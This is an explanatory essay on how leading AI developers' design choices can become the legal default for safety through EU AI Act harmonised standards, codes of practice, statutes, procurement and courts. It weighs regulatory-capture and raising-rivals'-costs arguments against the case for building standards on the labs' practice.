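# How leading AI developers can turn their own designs into the legal standard for safety

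## How a private safety standard becomes a legal requirement

Laws on AI safety mostly set goals and don't specify the engineering. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires providers of risky systems to govern their data properly, make the systems accurate and robust, and keep people able to oversee them. The detail comes from technical standards, codes of practice and the existing practices of careful companies. The largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, help shape all three. Critics argue that these companies' design choices therefore become what the law expects of everyone, which puts other ways of building safe AI at a disadvantage. Some others think the leading companies' practices are the best basis for a standard, while others think company influence does harm by weakening the rules. Judging between these views requires knowing how a document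 that no parliament voted on gains legal force, and how much.

### What a standard fixes

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something, such as designing a product, organising information or performing an activity. Technical standards cover the product, for example the shape of a connector or the procedure for a reliability test. Management standards cover the organisation that makes it, including who reviews risks and what records the firm keeps. Most standards come from standards bodies, which are usually private organisations where experts negotiate a text until they reach consensus. Some bodies consist almost entirely of companies, while others admit academics and civil society groups. Each body has its own rules on who takes part, sets the agenda and votes, and these rules can considerably affect the resulting standard.

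A company can also create a standard alone if enough of the market adopts its design. Mueller and Yoo's example is CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for running computations on its chips, which was for a time practically indispensable for training advanced AI models. Whatever its origin, a standard is not binding by itself. Market pressure drives its adoption until a law gives it more weight.

Much depends on whether the drafters write a design standard or a performance standard. A design standard for the cap on a pill bottle would prescribe its construction, such as a cap that the user presses down while turning and locking lugs of specified dimensions. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open. The American rules on child-resistant packaging are of this type, and they rely on a test. A panel of children aged roughly three and a half to just over four tries to open the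 package. At least 85 per cent of them must fail in the first five minutes, and at least 80 per cent must still have failed after an adult has shown them how and they have had five more minutes. Then 90 per cent of a panel of older adults must succeed. Push-and-turn caps, squeeze-and-turn caps and blister packs can all pass, and so can a new kind of closure, without its inventor having to justify the design.

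The line between design and performance standards is less clear than the definitions suggest, because a test can depend on a particular design. If the rule measured the force needed to twist the cap, it would look like a performance standard, but it would be useless to a maker of blister packs, which have no cap.

An architectural choice is any basic decision about how a developer builds, trains, releases or safeguards an AI system, not only the layout of its neural network. For example, a developer can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers or publish them so that anyone can run and alter the model. It can also rely on one very large training run to make a model capable, or prevent misuse by filtering requests rather than by removing dangerous material from the training data.

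A regulatory default is the design or practice that a rule treats as normal, so that anyone who departs from it must justify doing so. Defaults are weaker than mandates but harder to notice, since a rule can formally allow every method and still make one of them much easier to defend.

### Harmonised standards and the Commission's fallback

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the AI Act models its checks on existing European product-safety law. The Act's fullest requirements fall on "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring decisions or AI that serves as a safety component in a lift or medical device. These requirements are worded broadly. Article 10, for example, calls for data governance "appropriate" to the system's purpose, including steps against bias, and *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) observes that standards bodies will have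 to settle what is appropriate. That decision is not purely technical. Engineers disagree among themselves about how much bias is tolerable and by which measure, and so do lawyers.

Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* describes the steps that follow. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to the recognised European standards bodies. Its request for AI, completed in May 2023, covers ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. A joint committee of two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts most of the standards, and its members include many large technology companies. The committee can write its own text or, under standing agreements, adopt one from the international bodies ISO and IEC, with or without changes. Consultants then check the finished draft against the legislation. Finally, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in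 the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. Most CEN and CENELEC standards never go through this process, since only around a fifth of the roughly 19,000 exist to support EU law.

Once a standard is published in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity comes from Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a briefing from the Commission's scientific service, also makes the presumption conditional on publication. An authority can still show that a particular system falls short, but it starts from the assumption that the system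 complies, which is a major advantage for a company launching a product.

Following a harmonised standard remains voluntary, and a provider may show by other means that its system satisfies the Act. But in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it.

This process has only just begun for AI. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Systems that the Act lists by use were to meet them from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to December 2027. For AI in products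 that already have their own safety laws, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reasons include the late arrival of standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Late standards have therefore already helped to delay the law, although no company has yet had to rely on the presumption.

Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that neglects fundamental rights or does not match the request. It can do so only if no suitable standard has appeared in the Official Journal or is likely to within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and the Commission must withdraw them once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements.

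Common specifications, the official alternative to private standards, formally leave a provider less freedom than those standards do. A provider that departs from the specifications must "duly justify" that its solution meets the Act's requirements to at least an equivalent level, as the Osborne Clarke text shows. Article 40, which covers the private standards, contains no such clause. Article 41 offers some protection against incumbents' influence over drafting, because officials can bypass a committee that has failed, but they cannot do so merely because they would have preferred a different design.

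### Codes of practice

Lawmakers added general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the Act late in the negotiations and gave them separate rules and a separate instrument, the code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, may invite their providers to help draw up the code. Civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". The code covers documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, the management of serious risks.

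Codes rank legally below harmonised standards. Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The European Parliament and Council removed that power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers may rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard.

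Signing the general-purpose code is voluntary, but providers have fairly strong reasons to do so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way of demonstrating compliance on that subject. For a sister code on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission offers signatories a streamlined way to show compliance and focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July 2026. It also reported that the AI Office would begin enforcement against general-purpose providers on 2 August 2026, so a company that hasn't signed the general-purpose code now has a regulator to satisfy.

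Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act require providers who follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. This makes the code a regulatory default, even though following it creates no formal presumption of conformity. A signatory may still fail to do what it promised, and the Commission may still find a breach.

### Statutes, government purchasing and courts

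A legislature can also adopt a private standard as law. American states and cities have long done this with the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association, a private organization, writes and revises. A state chooses whether to adopt an edition, but once it does, an electrician who departs from that edition breaks the law unless local rules allow an exception.

Other statutes reward companies for following a standard. Since 2018, an Ohio business has been able to defend itself against certain data-breach lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO 27000 series. Texas's 2025 AI law offers a similar defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review, if it substantially complies with the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency,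 or with another recognised framework. Neither state makes it an offence to ignore these frameworks, but a company that does so cannot use the defence.

Governments matter as customers too. The US National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical instead of inventing their own, and federal policy extends this to what agencies buy. EU procurement law lets a public buyer specify a standard, but the buyer must add the words "or equivalent" and must accept a bid that uses a different method if the bidder proves it is equivalent. For a company that wants to sell to the state, the standard in the tender can matter more than anything in a safety statute.

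An industry practice can carry weight in court even if nobody has written it down. An American negligence case turns on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what others in the trade do is evidence of that but does not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, since a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that copies the leading companies can therefore cite their practice in its defense but could still be found negligent. If it omits a precaution that all of them take, the plaintiff can use that against it, and the developer will want a good explanation of what it did instead.

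European law uses the phrase "state of the art" in a similar way. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and a recital to the amendments treats safeguards as adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably work. Without the requirement that it demonstrably work, a safeguard would pass simply because the leading firms used it.

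### A developer who does it differently

Suppose a harmonised design standard on the misuse of general-purpose models is in force. It specifies a filter on incoming requests, a log of suspicious ones and a way to cut off abusive accounts. Company A runs a closed model on its own servers and already does all of this. Company B publishes its model's weights, so the model runs on other people's machines and the company can't filter requests or cut off users. Instead, it has kept the dangerous material out of the training data.

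Under Article 55, company A only has to show that its filter, log and cut-off exist and match the standard to gain the presumption of conformity on those points. Company B has to demonstrate alternative adequate means. In practice, B probably has to work out how much protection A's measures give, which a design standard may never state, and then find a test that compares them with cleaned training data. It must then persuade officials who have learned the subject from the standard. B has to make this case even if its method is safer, which it may well be.

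B would be in a better position if the drafters had written a performance standard. The standard might require that skilled testers, given a fixed number of hours, fail to get usable instructions for an attack out of the model. Both companies would then run the same test, but someone would still have to decide whether the testers may retrain the model first. That decision could determine who passes, because people who download B's weights can retrain the model, while A's customers may not be able to.

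The size of the burden also varies across the Act. Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess its own system if it applies the harmonised standards in full. If it applies them only in part, or not at all, it must go through a notified body, an outside assessor with official standing. Every provider must do so where no standard or common specification exists, so publishing a standard creates the advantage of self-assessment. For the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, from education to border control, providers assess themselves whether or not they follow a standard. The difference there is much smaller and concerns what the provider's own file has to prove if an authority inspects it.

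### Three claims to keep apart

The accusation that incumbents turn their designs into law contains three separate claims, and people often present evidence for one as if it supported the others.

One claim is that incumbents change the text of standards, codes and laws, or set the practice that courts and regulators look to. The evidence should include a clause that changed because a company pressed for it, since a seat on the committee does not prove influence.

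Another claim is that the resulting text favours the incumbents' architectural choices over the alternatives, as the imagined standard favours company A. This could be true without any lobbying, if the drafters described the systems they knew. It could also be false even where companies had heavy influence, for instance if they used their seats to make the text vague.

The last is about exclusion, known in competition law as foreclosure. This means that rivals leave the market, or face costs too high to compete, because the text favours another company's design. A default that gives company B an extra month of paperwork is a nuisance, but it is foreclosure only if the burden keeps B's model off the market or makes it uncompetitive. B might also fail for other reasons, such as the price of computing power.

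## The case that safety standards protect the firms that write them

Some critics believe that the leading AI companies shape the safety rules, that the rules therefore suit the systems those companies already run, and that competitors who build differently pay more or leave the market as a result.

Aidan Gomez, who runs a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, made this accusation in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a post of 13 September 2026. The post followed a summer of proposals from the leading labs. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that AI executives at a G7 meeting asked governments to share some oversight with them through a common framework for setting standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "pacing the frontier", which the Federation of American Scientists'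 *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes as including independent evaluators inside the labs and coordinated safety standards. The labs also asked for an antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Gomez writes that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. He calls the leading labs a cartel and offers two precedents.

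One example dates from 1975, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to use bond ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. The Commission recognised only three firms' ratings, and the companies that issued the bonds paid those firms to grade them. It later admitted four more firms, a fact Gomez leaves out, but mergers had brought the number back to three by 2000. Even so, the Commission had made a few firms' ratings legally necessary without publishing any criteria by which others could qualify. The three firms went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

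The other precedent is a European exemption from competition law, granted in 1985, that let car makers control who sold and serviced their vehicles. The makers had argued that they had to decide who was qualified to handle modern cars because the cars were complex and safety-critical. This precedent is closer to the AI case because the makers used safety to justify keeping others out. Neither precedent involves a rule that favoured one design over another, so they support Gomez's argument about exclusion much more than the argument about architectural choices.

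Gomez also competes with the companies he accuses. Cohere installs models on its customers' premises and publishes the weights of some of them. Its co-founder Nick Frosst called technology that users don't control "just another piece of tech oligarchy control" in a post quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Cohere would probably lose business under a standard written around closed models on the developer's servers. This commercial interest is a reason to discount Gomez's word "cartel", but his argument has to be judged on its merits.

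Writers on monopoly, who have no product to sell, make a similar case. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want their own regulator because new regimes are far easier to control than old ones. She would keep ordinary liability law, state attorneys general and private lawsuits, and add safety laws. A company that captured the federal regulator would then still face state enforcement and private lawsuits.

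In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. He also sets out the harms and injustices that captured rules could produce. The economic models below mostly leave out political advantage, but a company might accept lower profits in return for a lasting say in what everyone else may build.

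### Why an industry would want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new entrants, hold back substitute products or help fix prices. Economists had long explained regulation mainly as the public's remedy for monopoly and other market failures.

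Legislators accept this because the gains are concentrated and the costs are spread out. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers one dollar a year and brings each of five companies $20 million, the companies will gladly pay for lobbyists, but hardly any customers will take the time to learn about the rule.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits had an engineering purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but they also affected competition between trucks and railways. He found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where rail journeys were long, so trucks took less business from the railways. Road quality also mattered, so the limits were at least partly about engineering.

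In Stigler's main examples, an industry gains because a rule exists and the state enforces it, which is also what Gomez fears. But people often use the word "capture" for cases where an industry gains because an agency doesn't enforce its rules. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a short essay, gives one such case, the Minerals Management Service, as a textbook example of Stigler's theory. This American agency oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010. It had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports.

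Stigler mostly treats an industry as a single interest. His theory therefore isn't enough to analyze the accusation about AI, which is that some developers gain at the expense of others.

### When a costly rule pays

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can profit from something that raises its own costs, provided that it burdens competitors more. For this to happen, the market price must rise by more than the dominant firm's average cost at the output it already sells.

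In a hypothetical example, a leading AI developer sells 100 million units of service a year at $10 each. Its average cost is $7 per unit, so it earns $300 million. Smaller rivals together sell 50 million units. A new safety rule adds $1 to the leader's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals'.

The rivals now offer less at any given price. Suppose each $1 increase in price reduces total demand by 10 million units and leads the rivals to supply 20 million more. If the leader keeps selling 100 million units, the price must rise to $12 for supply to match demand again. The last column of the table shows a rule that costs the leader the same $1 but adds only $1.20 to the rivals' costs.

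| | Before the rule | Rivals' costs rise by $3 | Rivals' costs rise by $1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $12 | $10.80 |
| Leader's average cost | $7 | $8 | $8 |
| Leader's sales | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Rivals' sales | 50 million | 30 million | 42 million |
| Leader's profit | $300 million | $400 million | $280 million |

Both rules raise the leader's cost by $1. The harsher rule raises the price by $2, so the leader earns $100 million more. The milder one raises the price by only 80 cents, so the leader loses $20 million. A leader that cared only about profit would lobby for the harsher rule and against the milder one.

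The strategy can work even if the rivals stay in business. The leader also doesn't need to sell at a loss for years, as it would if it tried to drive them out with low prices, because its customers pay for the strategy from the first day.

A rule can burden companies unequally even if its requirements are the same for all of them. A testing programme that costs $50 million adds 50 cents to the cost of each unit for a developer that sells 100 million units, and $10 for one that sells 5 million. The smaller developer may never earn back the $50 million.

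The strategy fails if developers the rule doesn't cover can supply the market. If foreign developers can meet all demand at $10, the price stays at $10 and the harsher rule costs the leader $100 million. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as a sign that the market is still open to newcomers. An American lab that hoped to gain from costly rules would therefore also want the rules to bind Chinese models, or want those models kept out. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suspects the largest American companies of wanting this, along with an end to their battles with each other.

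### A requirement that one design cannot meet

Costs can also differ because of how a company works rather than how large it is. In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson described such a case in American coal mining. Large mines had brought in machines, while many small ones still depended on manual labour. A high union wage therefore hurt the small mines more, even though it applied across the whole industry.

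An AI safety rule that adds little to one developer's costs can be impossible for another to meet. Suppose a developer must be able to withdraw a model from all users within 24 hours of finding a dangerous flaw. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can switch it off, and keeping that ability ready might cost it 10 cents a unit. A company that has published its model's weights can't comply at any price, because it can't delete the copies on other people's machines.

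If all the rivals in the example published their weights, the rule would remove all 50 million of their units from the lawful market. The price would rise to $15, where buyers want only the leader's 100 million units, and the leader's profit would reach $790 million. This assumes there is no other closed developer. If there were several, they would expand and compete away most of the gain. The open design would still be off the lawful market, but no single company would have gained much from its removal.

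Such a clause is harder to correct than an ordinary compliance cost. An exemption for small companies wouldn't help a large one that publishes its weights, and neither would longer deadlines or subsidies. A survey of compliance costs could miss the problem altogether, because it would reach only the developers still in the market, who would report 10 cents a unit.

The clause might still be good policy. Developers can't recall a model once its weights are open, which is a real defect if a flaw is dangerous enough, and a regulator may then have to rule out open weights for that model. So a design's failure to pass doesn't show that the rule protects anybody's profits. It matters more whether the drafters started from the harm they wanted to prevent and asked if another method, such as longer testing before release, could prevent it. If they started from a control that the leading companies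 already had, the critics have a much better case.

### Sincere advocates and interested firms

Lobbyists for the leading companies would struggle to get such rules passed by pointing to their own profits. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for American regulators, explains how businesses find allies for rules that benefit them. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their lawful competitors had to shut. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to support those politicians.

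Baptists and bootleggers care about different parts of a rule. Baptists want less drinking and may not mind much how the law achieves it. Bootleggers care a great deal about the method, because they profit when a law closes the stores but would be ruined by a campaign that persuaded their customers to stay sober. In AI, a safety advocate may press hard for testing before release but leave the choice of test to technical experts, many of whom work for the leading labs.

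The R Street Institute applies Yandle's theory to AI. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that alliances between advocates and companies need not be cynical, because people in the industry can share the advocates' worries. Advocates help decide which problems lawmakers take seriously, since most lawmakers know little about the field. Companies then have an advantage in shaping the details because they understand the systems better than officials do. Large companies have also already paid to organise themselves politically, while entrepreneurs who have not yet founded their companies have no lobbyists.

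Companies' technical safety work can have a similar effect on lawmakers' attention. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that evaluations, alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as intended) and open-source releases can redirect regulators' focus. Publishing a model therefore doesn't put a company above suspicion.

In AI, the same person can be both Yandle's Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and his bootlegger, who profits from it. Someone who owns shares in a lab and fears what it builds can have both motives. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. Yandle's argument holds whichever motive is stronger, so proof that the signatories are sincere wouldn't refute it.

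The argument also doesn't show that a standard is unnecessary, since almost any popular rule benefits some company, including rules the public needs. In the 1980s, DuPont came to support international limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It was the largest maker of those chemicals and expected to sell the substitutes, but the limits were still needed to protect the ozone layer.

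R Street concludes that private arrangements should play a larger part in governing AI, citing insurers and credit-rating agencies as firms that provide such services in other fields. Gomez uses the rating agencies as a warning. R Street could reply that the damage came from the government's designation of the agencies, which made it hard for customers to go elsewhere. But voluntary AI standards can also gain official status, through a statute, a public tender or a court's view of reasonable care. Leaving the standards to private bodies therefore doesn't remove the danger, and the leading companies may have more influence over those bodies than over a legislature.

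### Why an early standard tends to stay

A standard can keep favouring one design long after anyone has stopped lobbying for it. Economists call this lock-in. Each new adopter of a design makes it harder for the next one to choose differently. W. Brian Arthur modelled the process in 1989 with two competing technologies whose value to a new user grows with the number of existing users.

Safety assessment could work the same way. Suppose that some assessors prefer method A and others prefer method B. Each assessor gives her preferred method 10 points and the other 6, then adds a point to each method for every company that already uses it, since earlier cases make the work easier. Once A leads by five companies, even assessors who prefer B give A the higher score, so everyone chooses A from then on. An early run of companies that happened to use A would be enough to produce this result, even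 if B were better.

Legal recognition makes a safety standard harder to revise. Officials learn to read one type of safety file, auditors train their staff on it, and companies build software to produce it. Those that have paid for this work have good reason to resist a revision that would make their spending worthless, and they can delay it if the standards body works by consensus.

Lock-in protects the design that came first, even if it isn't an incumbent's. The leading AI developers benefit mainly because they already have working systems to describe when drafters begin writing a standard. Researchers also disagree about how often lock-in preserves a worse technology. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but in 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found little good evidence that the alternative, the Dvorak keyboard, was better. A critic who blames lock-in for an AI standard should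 be able to name a better method that the standard keeps out.

### Intent, and what would refute the view

Much of this can happen without anyone planning it. Engineers who draft a standard tend to describe the controls they know. In the worked example, the leader earns its extra $100 million whether it lobbied for the rule or fought it. Lock-in requires only that a series of people each make the convenient choice. Yandle's bootleggers act out of self-interest, but they don't have to deceive anybody.

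Stigler's claim that an industry acquires regulation depends on firms seeking it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a demanding test for anyone who alleges capture. The critic must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for the change. A critic who can't meet this test might still show that a rule has made the incumbents' design the regulatory default.

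"Cartel" is the strongest claim, because it requires competitors to agree with each other. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026) reported that a September 2026 lawsuit alleges the labs unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, but that the plaintiffs have not proved it in court. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that these companies could hold a cartel together, because they compete fiercely and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part in one. That is a fair objection to Gomez's word, but it hardly affects Salop and Scheffman's argument. Several closed developers that detest each other can still each ask for the same clause, because it suits each of them.

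The theory that safety standards protect the firms that write them is hard to test if it treats a lab's support for a rule as an attempt to keep out competitors and its opposition as recklessness. A testable version would predict that the leading companies favour rules that burden their rivals more than themselves and resist rules that do the opposite. The claim about their influence would be weaker if they regularly pressed for duties that applied only to the largest developers, or if drafting records showed that their proposals on design usually failed.

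The leading AI companies are not campaigning together to outlaw open weights, which counts somewhat against this view. Nearly every large AI company, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter in support of open-weight models in July 2026, according to BetaKit. Anthropic did not, but Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It does want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Signing a letter is easy, though, and a clause like the 24-hour withdrawal rule could exclude open models without anybody proposing a ban. The companies' requests in drafting committees would be better evidence.

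The claim that safety standards favour some designs would be wrong if developers with unusual designs could satisfy regulators by their own methods about as quickly and cheaply as everyone else.

Exclusion is the hardest of the three to test. R Street Institute reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and that five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead, with another ten close behind. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a boom in applications built on technologies that a small, entrenched oligopoly controls, and it favours regulating that oligopoly in advance over suing it afterwards. The two accounts partly concern different layers of the industry. R Street's figures also come from a market where few AI safety rules applied, so they are weak evidence of what such rules will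 do.

Prices may well keep falling even under strict rules because the technology keeps improving, so the useful comparison is with what would have happened without the rule. If prices fell as quickly and newcomers entered as often in places that adopted the rule as in similar places that did not, and open-weight developers kept their share in both, it would be hard to argue that the rule had shut anyone out.

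## The case for building standards on the leading labs' practice

Other people expect the leading labs to shape and improve safety standards. They argue that the labs know most about how advanced models fail, and that rules written without this knowledge would be unworkable or soon out of date. They also think that a practice companies have already tried is a safer choice for a minimum standard than an untried one, and that a shared minimum stops competitors from cutting corners.

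Mueller and Yoo supply much of the theory. They argue that some institution will inevitably write detailed specifications for AI, whether a legislature, an agency, a standards body or the courts through a series of rulings, so the important question is which one. They compare private standards bodies with actual regulators rather than with an ideal process that would be democratic, expert and fast all at once, because the procedures that make rule-making accountable also slow it down. But they are defending open bodies, where companies sit alongside academics and civil society groups, so their argument only partly supports the labs' influence.

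### What the labs know

The company that builds a model is usually the first to learn how it fails, from its own tests and from what users do with it. Governments struggle to hire people with this experience, since salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000. They would also need specialists in each area rather than a few generalists, because a test for a self-driving car is of little use for checking a diagnostic tool.

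Mueller and Yoo see the harm from this gap in the first draft of the EU's AI Act. European officials spent more than a year on rules that assumed each AI system would serve a particular purpose. Then ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, which led them to add general-purpose models to the Act late in the process. OpenAI had released several GPT models before ChatGPT, and its engineers would have been very unlikely to write rules that overlooked them.

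Their other example gives weaker support for basing standards on the labs' practice. The AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, both used the amount of training computation to decide which models needed the strictest rules. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek-R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less training computation. Mueller and Yoo cite this as a case of law falling behind technology. But a standard based on the leading American labs' practice in 2024 would probably also have assumed that advanced models required very large training runs, because those labs relied on them.

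Expertise in one design doesn't necessarily qualify a company to judge another. What a lab learns about a model's abilities, such as how much it helps with a cyberattack, applies however the developer releases the model. Its knowledge of safeguards applies less widely. For example, a company that has spent years detecting abusive accounts may have little evidence on whether clean training data still protects a model after other people have retrained it.

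OpenAI and Google have released some open-weight models, but experience with open weights doesn't guarantee that a developer will choose a suitable test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) points out that Meta tested Llama 3, whose weights it published, by checking whether the model complied with harmful requests. That test would have suited a model that stayed on the developer's servers, but it didn't allow for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply.

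### Private standards and regulation compared

Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with conventional regulation on four dimensions, and they admit a danger on each.

| Dimension | Advantage of private standards | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Governance architecture | Rival standards compete, and companies adopt those that work | Companies may ignore a standard or choose a lax one |
| Stakeholder involvement | People who build the systems help write the text | Large companies may steer the text, and others may be unable to afford to take part |
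| Agility | Committees can revise a text without a new law | A committee may act too early, or shut people out to save time |
| Scale | One standard can work in many countries | Governments may use the committee to fight their rivals |

Standards bodies also compete with each other. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and formed a new body with other browser developers. Companies can't opt out of a government mandate this way. The US government once promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device that gave law enforcement a way to read messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government dropped it within a few years. If the chip had been compulsory, everyone would have had to use a flawed device.

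Mueller and Yoo concede that a large company may capture a standard, steering it so that it raises smaller rivals' costs, and that less expert participants may not notice. Such companies employ full-time standards staff who can answer every proposal, which a consumer group can't afford. But Mueller and Yoo reply that regulators face the same pressure, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times more informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency than public-interest groups did.

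They also note that AI companies disagree with each other. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build applications want different things, which could restrain the leading labs. Nvidia, for instance, can sell chips to whoever runs a model, so it has reason to resist a clause that only closed developers can meet.

Voting rules also matter, because consensus in a standards body doesn't require unanimity. If civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants and most of them object, the body can still declare a consensus. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants instead. That would protect civil society, but it wouldn't protect an unusual design, because a company that publishes its model weights would still belong to the industry group, where developers that keep theirs private could outnumber it.

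Mueller and Yoo also criticise some of the bodies now writing AI standards. ISO and IEC admit participants only through national standards organisations, and their main standard on managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs to read. This weakens the comparison, because it is partly between today's regulators and standards bodies as they could be after reform.

### Several private regulators instead of one

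*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central government regulator would be no safer from capture. It draws on public-choice economics, which treats officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with incentives of their own. A central regulator would depend on the labs for information and give every other threatened interest one obvious place to lobby. Lawyers or doctors, for example, could press for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball worries less about the technology companies, which he thinks have rarely lobbied for protection against newcomers in recent decades. He wrote before the labs asked for an antitrust exemption.

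Under his plan, a government commission would license several private regulators, each with its own standards. A developer could choose one regulator and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed when users misused its models could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if a regulator negligently certifies a company whose model then causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and every other company it certified loses its protection too. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But the threat becomes less believable as more labs choose the same regulator. If one regulator certified all the leading labs, revoking its licence would expose nearly all of them to lawsuits at once,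 so the commission might hold back, much as governments hesitate to let the largest banks fail.

The plan offers unusual designs some protection, because open-weight developers could have standards of their own. Ball thinks these developers would do worse in court. A closed developer can always add stronger safeguards than an open one, so a plaintiff could always name a precaution that even a careful open developer hadn't taken. If Ball is right, critics such as Zephyr Teachout, who would keep ordinary liability law, may also end up favouring closed models.

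Ball requires the private regulators to show that they are independent of the industry, and he does not propose that the labs write the standards. To keep the regulators independent, he suggests measures such as making their staff sell shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry.

### Whether the labs' practice has been tested

The internet is the best precedent for standardising what already works. In the 1980s ISO planned a complete set of network standards in advance, with the backing of many governments, but the result was needlessly complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force required working software before it approved a standard, and its protocols were widely adopted instead. Mueller and Yoo conclude that an untried AI standard might give only an illusion of safety.

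However, a practice can be in use for years without a real test. Engineers notice when a network protocol fails because messages don't arrive, but a safeguard against a rare catastrophe can look sound for a long time only because nobody has seriously attacked it.

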